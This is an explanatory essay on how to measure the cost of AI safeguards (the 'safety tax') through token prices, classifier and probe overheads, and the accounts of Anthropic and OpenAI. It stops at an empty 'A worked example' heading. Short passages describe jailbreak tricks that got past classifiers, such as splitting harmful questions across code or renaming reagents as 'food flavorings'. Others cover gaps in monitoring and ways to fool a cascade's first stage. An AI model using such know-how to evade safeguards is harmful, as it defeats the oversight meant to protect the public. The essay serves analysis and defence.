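# Measuring the safety tax through inference pricing and market share

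## What the safety tax is and what a token price contains

The safety tax is what an AI company or its customers give up because the company sells its model with safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harm from the model. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a separate model or small add-on that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. Other safeguards include monitoring, keeping customers' data for later review, and testing before release. Safeguards use computing power and staff time, and they sometimes block harmless work. The size of the tax matters because companies in a competitive market may drop protections that make their product more expensive or less useful than a rival's, which is an old worry in AI safety.

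Companies publish their prices, and at least one large marketplace publishes how much text each model processes. Measuring the safety tax from these figures is hard because a price reflects more than the cost of safety, and researchers have used "safety tax" for several different losses.

### How companies bill for tokens

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces of text that are each about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, according to *Pricing*, the rate page of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Businesses that build a model into their own software reach it through an API (an interface between programs). They pay a list price per million tokens, with one rate for the tokens they send (input) and another for the tokens they get back (output). Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's rates as $8 per million input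 tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50.

Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens because output costs more to produce. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model takes in a whole prompt in a single pass but has to generate its answer step by step. Reasoning tokens, the intermediate working that some models produce before they answer, cost the most to serve. If a customer sends the same long instructions with every request, the provider can keep the processed version and skip the repeated work, so these cached tokens cost the least. On Fable 5.2, a token read from the cache costs $0.20 per million, a fortieth of the ordinary input rate.

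The list price is only a starting point for the effective price, which is what a customer pays per completed task after caching, discounts, retries and blocked requests. Anthropic halves its rates for batch jobs that can wait, adds 10% for requests that must stay in the United States, and negotiates discounts with some large buyers. In one of its worked examples, an hour-long coding session on Claude Opus 5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.705, including $0.08 for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the bill drops by a quarter to $0.525, with no change in any list price. A safeguard that changed costs by 1% would be hard to detect among differences this large.

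Demirer and colleagues distinguish a model's maker, which trains it, from its inference host, which runs it on a cluster of chips and sells the output. One company can do both. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and also through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other makers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Meta, have released open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so any company with the hardware can host them. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, with more than 20 competing to serve some of the same models. Many buyers reach these hosts through OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends each request to a host based on price, speed or availability.

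Competition between hosts pushes down the price of an open-weight model, while the maker of a closed model controls access to it and can keep its price higher and steadier. Safeguards can also differ between hosts of the same open-weight model, which complicates measuring the safety tax. A maker's classifiers generally run on its own servers and are not released with the model's parameters, so each host decides which safeguards to add.

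### From alignment tax to safety tax

The term "safety tax" comes from "alignment tax". Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the first version of the idea concerned time. In a piece that the Effective Altruism Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, argued that a careful project would take longer than one that cut every corner, by at least 50% or two years, whichever was less. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, seems to have supplied the name. Wiktionary's earliest example of *alignment tax* is from a talk he gave in August 2019, where he called it "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He meant the gap in competence between a system that robustly tries to do what its user wants and the most capable system the user could otherwise have.

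Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested for that gap in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They compared how models of very different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, performed with and without a prompt containing 4,600 words of sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt made small models worse at tasks such as coding, but large ones did about as well with it, so their tax was close to zero. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) explained in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a low tax is desirable because a high one would give developers an incentive to leave highly capable systems unaligned.

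By 2025 researchers were also using "safety tax" for the same loss, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two terms as one. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues took s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Training on short, fixed refusals reduced the share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 63.4 to 32.5. Training on refusals with long written-out reasoning lowered the score only to 56.3, but 30.8% of the harmful questions still drew harmful answers.

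On a different model, the long-form refusals lowered the score on GPQA, a science test, by only one point, so even in this narrow sense the safety tax varies. Huang and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure, not one that a company had tuned for a product. The training that halved the model's score took only about ten minutes on eight chips, so a provider's spending on a safeguard is a poor guide to how the safeguard affects the product.

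The technical meaning is still in use. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as a model's reasoning performance after safety training minus its performance before, and counts the difference as a tax only when it is negative.

Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment work at OpenAI, made the connection to money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he published no later than January 2023, he separated lost performance from development expense and from delay before release. He then proposed to measure lost performance by the extra computing an aligned model needs to get back to its old score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. Counting only the three extra answers, as in the first case, would make it 30%.)

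Leike also argued that customers who care about the lost ability can move to a competitor. API customers can switch easily, he noted, and being even 10% more expensive might lose a company many of its customers in the long run. He allowed that the tax can be negative, since most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. That preference did not reflect content restrictions, which he thought might impose their own tax.

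The economic sense of "safety tax" still concerns a market, as in Leike's usage, but it involves a different comparison from the one Huang and colleagues make between a model before and after training. Buyers compare services, and many of a service's safeguards, such as classifiers, monitoring and data retention rules, are outside the model. The relevant baseline is therefore the same service without its safeguards, which usually nobody sells.

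### Four losses under one name

Four quantities go by the name of safety tax in this economic sense, and people often slide from one to another.

Safeguard cost is what the provider spends on safeguards. It can change quickly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and a later design added about 1%.

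The price effect is the part of that cost that customers pay through higher prices. Economists call this share of the cost the pass-through, and it is zero when the provider absorbs the whole cost.

Lost usefulness comes from false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard flags or blocks. Some providers reduce this loss with a fallback, which sends a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic says that in most Claude applications, requests to Fable 5.2 go to Opus 4.8 if the cybersecurity safeguards flag them and to Opus 5 if the biology safeguards do.

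Lost sales are the revenue that disappears when customers buy less, leave, or never sign up.

Safeguard costs, price rises, lost usefulness and lost sales should not be added together, because they overlap and have different units. A price rise moves part of the safeguard cost from the provider to the customer, so adding the two counts the same dollars twice. Lost sales overlap with the others because customers leave over higher prices or blocked requests. Cost and price are measured in dollars per million tokens, while lost usefulness is measured in tasks that fail or come out worse, and its value depends on whose tasks they are.

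### Writing the price down

A simple identity shows where safeguards enter a price:

*p* = *m* × (*c* + *s*)

Here *p* is the price of a million tokens of some type, and *c* is the cost of serving one more million without safeguards. Safeguards add *s* to that cost, so the overhead is *s* divided by *c*. The markup, *m*, is the price divided by the total serving cost, *c* + *s*. The equation applies separately to input, output and cached tokens because each type has its own cost.

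Only the price *p* is public. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse, dividing a provider's price by one plus its margin to get its cost, and assumes the buying platform does not know that margin. Without the margin, the price alone can't determine how much an overhead is worth in dollars. At an output price of $40, a markup of 2 implies a serving cost of $20, so a 1% overhead is worth about 20 cents. A markup of 5 implies a cost of $8 and an overhead of about 8 cents.

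The cost *c* also varies. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, traces it to chips, memory bandwidth and energy, and notes that it falls as a host processes more requests together. *SnowballCost* (2026) models a host that earns by the token but pays for its servers by the second, so its cost per token is the cost of a second of server time divided by the tokens produced in that second. When a few very long answers slow a server down, the cost per token rises even though the model, the price and the safeguards are unchanged.

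The markup, *m*, has to cover profit and the costs that do not grow with each extra token, including research, training and safety testing before release. So *s* captures the safeguards that run on every request, while some of the remaining safety spending is in *m*, where it looks the same as profit.

The identity does not include lost usefulness or lost sales. A hypothetical case shows how much these can differ from changes in cost and price. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, each of whom sends the same number of requests and buys a billion tokens a month at $20 per million. Serving them costs $10 per million, so the markup is 2. The provider then adds a biology classifier that costs another $0.10 per million, a 1% overhead that comes to $100,000 a month. Because the provider keeps the price at $20, the markup falls to 1.98, and anyone who compares the price lists from before and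 after will find no tax.

A classifier might wrongly block only one harmless request in 2,000, with all of those requests coming from one vaccine laboratory. With half its work blocked, the laboratory moves to an open-weight model from another host, and the provider loses $20,000 a month, or 0.1% of its sales. The safeguard was close to prohibitive for the laboratory but had no practical effect on the other 999 customers. In the opposite case, a classifier never makes a mistake but adds 20% to cost, which drives away the most price-sensitive customers.

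From outside, the laboratory's departure would look much like that of a customer who left to save money, especially if the new model was also cheaper. Measurement therefore starts with the cost of the safeguards, because without an estimate of *s* nobody can tell whether a price difference is the right size to be a safety tax. The next step is to trace that cost into the provider's own price. Comparisons between providers can follow, but they require caution. *Position: LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) found that output prices at US vendors were roughly 3 to 30 times those at Chinese vendors in April 2026. It did not attribute the gap to any single cost, and a 1% overhead cannot explain it. Buyers are studied last, because separating the customers who left over price from those who left over blocked requests requires knowing how much the safeguards moved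 the price.

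## Costing the safeguards that run on every request

A safeguard that runs on every request adds computation to every token. Published estimates of this overhead range from under 1% to about 25% of the model's own computation. Better engineering explains part of that range, and the rest comes from differences in what people counted and what they divided it by.

### Where the 23.7% came from

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case. They defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted topics, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one classifier that reads the user's prompt and another that reads the answer as it appears and can cut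 it off partway. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests on chemical weapons, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

To estimate the overhead, Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from the Claude.ai chat service, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. The input classifier reads the whole input and produces one token, its verdict. The output classifier reads the answer and produces no tokens, because an extra layer turns its internal state directly into a score. The researchers priced all these tokens at Anthropic's API rates.

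Anyone can reproduce the published figure of 23.7% from the prices at the time. Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku cost $0.80 and $4. The average exchange on Sonnet therefore cost 6.71 cents. Passing the same 19,930 tokens through the two Haiku classifiers cost 1.59 cents, or 23.8% as much, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of screening Sonnet with Haiku at about 25%, which looks like the same estimate, rounded.

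The 23.7% is therefore a price ratio for one mix of traffic, in which input made up 97% of the tokens. The classifiers generate almost no output, so the overhead is smaller when output makes up more of the traffic. For a customer who sends 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, Sonnet would cost 1.8 cents and the classifiers 0.16 cents, an overhead of 9%. Using prices in place of costs also assumes that Anthropic has the same markup on both models. If Sonnet's markup were twice Haiku's, the true overhead would be about 47%.

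The other published drawback was a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. An earlier prototype, with Sonnet-sized classifiers and thresholds that put security first, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

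### Why a larger model carries the same classifier more easily

A separate classifier's cost depends on how much text it reads, not on the size of the model that wrote it. In the price identity, a larger model increases *c* but leaves *s* unchanged, so the relative overhead shrinks.

For the same average exchange, the two classifiers cost 1.59 cents whichever model they guard. If they guarded Haiku itself, the overhead would be 89%. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) similarly warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring a model with a comparably capable one could double the cost. On Sonnet the overhead is 24%. On Claude Opus 4, whose list price was five times Sonnet's, it would be just under 5%. List prices may exaggerate the difference in running costs between the two models, though. If Opus 4 cost only twice as much as Sonnet to run, the overhead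 would be 12%.

A provider may want a larger classifier for a more capable model, because such a model can give more dangerous help and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers resisted jailbreaks better. Even so, the percentage overhead measured on one model is a poor guide to the overhead on another. For example, a provider that runs the same classifier on a cheap model and an expensive one has a different percentage overhead on each.

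### Escalating only the suspicious requests

Since most requests are harmless, a provider can screen everything with a cheap classifier and pass only the suspicious cases to an expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the average cost of such a cascade as

*C* = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂

Here *C*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *C*₂ is the cost of the second, and *f* is the escalation rate, the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes to the second. The formula omits harmful requests because they are a negligible part of ordinary traffic.

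Anthropic keeps its real costs confidential, so the researchers used illustrative ones, expressed as percentages of the guarded model's computing. Running a large classifier on every request adds 25%, and running a very small one adds 0.6%. Running the small one first and escalating 10% of requests to the large one adds 0.6% + 10% × 25%, or 3.1%. The second stage accounts for 2.5 points of that, so halving the escalation rate would save more than cutting the first stage's computing to zero.

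The escalation rate should be measured in tokens. If suspicious conversations are twice as long as average, escalating 10% of conversations sends 20% of the text to the expensive classifier.

A cascade can be more accurate than its own second stage because the two classifiers make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues tried one on requests for help with cyberattacks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. However, an attacker who fools the cheap first stage never reaches the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that good results on a fixed set of tests may not hold up against attackers who look for that gap.

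### Reusing the model's own work

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and then normally discards them. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. A probe reuses computation that the model has already done, instead of processing the conversation from scratch as a separate classifier must.

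A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Gemma 3 27B, Google's open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many, by the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter. By the same rule, Gemma itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the model's computation.

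Probes used to be too inaccurate for this job, partly because the training labels apply to whole conversations while the probe has to score every token. Plain training would teach it to give high scores to a harmless opening just because some conversations that begin that way turn harmful later. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger it. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the system, their probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is tolerable in a first stage that escalates requests instead of refusing them.

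### How the overhead fell to about 1%

Work on the January 2026 system began with a security problem. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful question across computer code, or to have the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Classifiers that read the prompt and the answer separately missed these tricks. The first fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It more than halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but used 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers.

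The next design was a cascade. Its first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the formula puts its cost at about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second stage on all traffic. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, mainly because a newer second-stage classifier cut the cost threefold by itself. Everything else, including the cascade, accounted for less than a factor of two.

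By then the first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so the researchers replaced it with a probe. That brought *C*₁ close to zero, and the escalation rate fell to 5.5%. The formula gives 0.055, a 7.9-fold reduction from 0.43, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction the paper reports. Most of this reduction came from the first stage's near-zero cost, since a probe with the old escalation rate of 10% would still have cut the total by a factor of 4.3. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system gives the probe's and classifier's scores nearly equal weight.

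The paper compares four versions and gives each one's overhead as a percentage of the previous classifier system's overhead. The final 3.5% therefore does not mean that the safeguard makes Claude 3.5% more expensive to serve. The third column below converts the figures to percentages of the cost of running the model, assuming that the previous system added 23.7%.

| System | Computing (previous system = 100%) | Approximate overhead on the model | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
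|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 24% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The conversion is rough because the "previous system" in this comparison had a smaller output classifier than the one Sharma and colleagues priced, and it guarded a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

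Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, and the company's announcement does not include the calculation. At Haiku 4.5's list price of $1 per million input tokens, reading the average exchange from the 2025 study would cost 1.99 cents. Doing so 5.5% of the time would cost an average of 0.11 cents per exchange, which is 1.6% of the exchange's price on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3% on Opus 4.0. An overhead of around 1% is therefore plausible, but people outside the company cannot tell from these figures whether it is closer to 0.5% or 1.5%.

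Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two numbers come from different measurements. The 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model in a small sample. The 0.05% was the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a shadow deployment that scored real requests without acting on them. In the paper's comparison, the previous system refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the improvement was about a third. The two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Some of the flagged queries may also have been harmful, so the false positive rate may be below 0.05%.

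### What probes cost on real servers

Counting arithmetic operations leaves out the time a server spends moving activations and waiting for scores. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the full effect at Reflection AI. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and monitors Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. They served Beam on four Nvidia chips to 64 simultaneous users and released each token only after the probe had scored it.

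When the probe shared a chip with the model, the server produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth chip just for the probe, the server produced only 0.6% fewer tokens per second. The paper's abstract reports this smaller figure, which doesn't include the cost of the extra chip. If all five chips cost the same and the fifth does nothing else, the cost per token rises by about 26%, compared with 5% when the probe shares a chip. A provider could reduce the 26% increase by having one probe chip serve several copies of the model.

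The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found a smaller effect for a probe on another model, Ling-3.0-flash. The wait for the first token rose by between 0.9% and 2.3%, and the time between later tokens rose by less than 0.5%. The two tests show that a probe that needs almost no arithmetic can still take up several percent of a server's capacity. Because they used different models, chips and traffic, they don't establish which probe is more efficient.

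Delay affects the customer even when it adds nothing to the provider's bill. An extra delay of about a tenth of a second hardly matters in a chat, but an agent that calls the model 200 times in a row would finish about 19 seconds later. Some designs avoid most of this delay. As Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain, a small classifier that reads only the prompt can run alongside the model, and a cascade delays only the few requests it escalates.

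### Costs that the overhead figure leaves out

Some monitoring happens after the customer has the answer. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a system that keeps its monitoring probes off the path that generates the reply. If a probe falls behind, the system drops some of the data by default instead of slowing the model down. An overhead percentage doesn't measure the resulting gaps in monitoring.

OpenAI also uses delayed checks. Its Safety Reasoner model works through a written policy before classifying content, which makes it flexible but expensive to run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that small classifiers select the content the Safety Reasoner reviews, and that it sometimes runs while the user is already reading the reply. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing. If the other 84% went to serving the product, the overhead in the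 sense used here was 16/84, or 19%. OpenAI also says that it often starts with stricter policies and more computing when it releases a model and adjusts them later, so a measurement from launch week could overstate the lasting cost.

Probes are hard to use cheaply in delayed monitoring, because the activations are gone unless the provider saves them. For a model with the dimensions in the Gemma example, storing every activation as a 16-bit number would take about 377 gigabytes per million tokens. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about $7.50 a month, which is more than the price of processing the tokens on many models. The alternative is to run the saved text through a model again.

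Storing a million tokens of text, about 4 megabytes, would cost less than a hundredth of a cent a month at the same rate. The larger costs of keeping customers' data are likely to be protecting it and losing customers who won't allow it to be kept.

Human review could cost as much as the classifiers. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic mentions investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers but doesn't give the cost. Suppose a reviewer looks at every refused exchange and each review costs $1. With 20,000 tokens per exchange and a refusal rate of 0.05%, there is one review per 40 million tokens, which costs 2.5 cents per million. Sonnet's average price on that traffic was $3.37 per million, so at a markup of 2 the reviews would add 1.5% to the cost of serving it. Reviewing a tenth of the refusals would add 0.15%. An outsider who knows the computing overhead but not the review policy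 could easily misjudge the total cost of these safeguards by a factor of two.

The further cost of training a classifier falls in the markup and can be substantial. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, which is partly why they designed probes that could learn from short prompts.

### What a guardrail service charges

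Several companies sell screening as a separate product, which gives a public price for work that AI providers otherwise do internally. Microsoft has Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon has Bedrock Guardrails and Google has Model Armor. Not all of them bill by the token, so converting their prices to dollars per million tokens takes some care.

Microsoft bills Azure AI Content Safety by the text record, which holds up to 1,000 characters. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) gives a 2023 launch price of $0.75 per 1,000 records. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's question forum gave a later price of $0.38 (Salam, 2025, *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?*), which is weaker evidence than a price list. At four characters per token, 1,000 full records hold 250,000 tokens, so the launch price comes to $3 per million tokens and the later price to $1.52.

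Those conversions hold only for full records. A 100-character message is about 25 tokens but counts as a whole record, which raises the price to about $15 per million tokens. DeMichillie (2025), in *Azure AI Content Safety*, warns that the bill depends on how people use an application and is hard to predict. He adds that Microsoft offers a discount to customers who commit to very high, steady use.

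One open-weight alternative is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to whatever policy the user supplies. OpenRouter's page *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists two hosts for the smaller model, at $0.07 and $0.075 per million input tokens, about a twentieth of the Azure price.

On Azure, the average Claude.ai exchange from the 2025 study would fill 81 records and cost 3.1 cents to screen, which is 46% of the price of Sonnet's answer. Screening it with gpt-oss-safeguard would cost 0.15 cents, or about 2%, plus a little for the policy text and the model's reasoning. Anthropic's Haiku classifiers fall between the two, at 24%. The price of screening the same text can therefore vary twentyfold, but the comparison can't show which product is the best value, because they differ in what they detect and how well they detect it.

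These prices differ from the sellers' costs because each includes a markup, and Microsoft's also reflects its rounding rules and discounts for large buyers. The apparent halving of the Azure price between 2023 and 2025 could have come from cheaper computing, a smaller markup or both. An outside service also has to process every conversation from scratch, because it has no access to the activations of the model it protects. A retail price is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic or Google spends on a probe.

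However, a company that hosts an open-weight model and has no classifiers of its own pays the retail price for screening. Basic screening would add about 7 cents per million tokens, which is about 0.7% of the price of a model that sells for $10 per million tokens and about 35% of the price of one that sells for 20 cents.

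## Costing evaluation and reading company disclosures

Testing a model before release costs the same whether the model serves a thousand customers or a million, while the cost of running a classifier grows with every request it processes. Safety researchers' salaries, outside assessors' fees and legal work on compliance are also largely fixed costs, as are red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and bug bounties, which reward outsiders who report them. In the price identity, these fixed costs come out of the markup, *m*, so estimating them requires company accounts instead of price lists.

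### Spreading a fixed cost

Suppose a company spends *F* on fixed safety work in some period, sells *Q* million tokens and takes in revenue *R*. Then

cost per million tokens = *F* / *Q*

share of revenue = *F* / *R*

If a company has $10 billion in revenue and spends $100 million on safety, its safety spending is 1% of revenue. If it earns an average of $5 per million tokens, that 1% comes to 5 cents per million tokens.

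If sales double and safety spending stays the same, both figures halve. If spending rises by 50% while revenue doubles, the share still falls by a quarter. A falling share can therefore mean that a company has cut its safety work or expanded it more slowly than its sales.

The choice of period also matters, because a company tests a model before it earns anything from it. Annual accounts compare the cost of testing the next model with sales of the last one. An analyst could instead divide the cost of testing a model by everything the model earns before its successor arrives. If a model has $20 million of tests and $2 billion of lifetime sales, testing costs 1% of sales. If the successor arrives early and lifetime sales are only $1 billion, the same tests cost 2% of sales. Reusing tests from one model to the next would offset some of this increase.

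Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small companies. A $20 million cost is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. A host that runs someone else's open-weight model can skip the expense.

### What Anthropic's accounts contain

The most detailed public accounts of a leading AI company are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later.

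Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its main expenses were $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. These add up to $15.3 billion of about $17 billion in operating expenses, which leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else. Safety is not one of the three categories, but safety spending could exceed $1.7 billion because safety researchers' pay presumably counts as personnel and the computing for their tests as computing.

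These categories show what Anthropic bought but not how it was used. The research firm Sacra points out that the computing figure includes more than serving customers' requests, so it gives neither the cost of serving nor the cost of research. The filing also omits how many tokens Anthropic processed and what each one cost. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticizes this omission and contrasts it with the rules for oil and gas producers, which must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of a barrel. Similar rules for AI companies would reveal *Q* but not *F*.

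Profits don't reveal safety spending either, because other costs can change them by far more. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. An extra $100 million of safety spending would be undetectable in the resulting $1.5 billion change.

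The short-term contracts also make it harder to separate fixed costs from per-token costs. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its near-term costs are settled before customers send their requests. The cost of a safeguard can therefore change from one quarter to the next, depending on how much capacity is free. When the company has spare capacity, running a classifier on one more request costs it almost nothing. When capacity is full, the classifier uses computing that could have served a paying customer, or that Anthropic must replace at short-term rates, which the filing describes as significantly higher.

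Another complaint comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to do this, so the filing's tone is weak evidence of how much cost Anthropic would accept.

### OpenAI's accounts at second hand

The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, gives the main figures: revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Unlike the Anthropic categories above, these accounts include a figure for cost of revenue, which is roughly what a company spends to deliver what it sells. About 81% of that cost went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.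 The headline figures list no amount for safety.

Two companies can spend the same share of their costs on safety but very different shares of their revenue. Anthropic's operating costs for the first nine months of 2026 were about $34.5 billion, close to OpenAI's for all of 2025, but its revenue was much higher, at $33.2 billion. If each company had spent $500 million on fixed safety work in those periods, that would have been about 1.5% of costs at both, but 3.8% of revenue at OpenAI and 1.5% at Anthropic. The difference in revenue share would reflect OpenAI's larger losses rather than a heavier safety tax.

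Net losses are an even worse denominator. Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion over the nine months, but Strauss and O'Reilly trace most of it to an accounting rule about notes that will convert into shares. As the company's value rose, the shares it owed became worth more, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash.

### Hours, questions and outside assessors

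Companies also publish system cards, which describe a model and its tests, and risk reports, which assess the dangers of their models more broadly. These documents sometimes include the hours that testers worked, but they mainly cover methods and results, not budgets.

Multiplying the hours spent on testing by an hourly rate gives a rough cost. Sharma and colleagues estimated that outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the first Constitutional Classifiers. At an assumed $200 an hour, that labor would be worth more than $600,000. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all its test questions. Because a bounty pays only for results, the payout can be much smaller than the value of the work, which leaves some of the testers' labor unpaid.

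Other measures of effort are harder to convert into a cost. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions answers to more than two dozen questions about the report, but that count could represent twenty hours of work by Anthropic's staff or a thousand.

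In late 2026 both companies went further and brought assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic provides the six-person team with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot block publication. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

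On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

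OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, though he welcomes it and thinks the four assessors are good choices. Narrower access probably costs a company less in staff time and security, so the number of assessors is a poor basis for comparing the two programs' costs.

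The assessors' time costs little relative to these companies' revenue. At $25,000 to $100,000 per person-month, Apollo's 24 person-months (six people for four months) would cost between $600,000 and $2.4 million, or at most 0.02% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The AI company may not pay all of it. Anthropic, for example, wants its evaluators to be financially independent of it, and if donors pay a nonprofit evaluator's salaries, that part of the cost doesn't appear in the AI company's accounts.

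The larger costs are probably indirect. Franzen reports that some of Anthropic's agreements with evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. A 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $10 billion claim has an expected cost of $1 million a year, about as much as a small team of assessors.

Another risk is that secrets will leak to competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic also considers information about computing commercially sensitive, so even an assessor who learns what the tests cost may be unable to publish it.

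### A worked example

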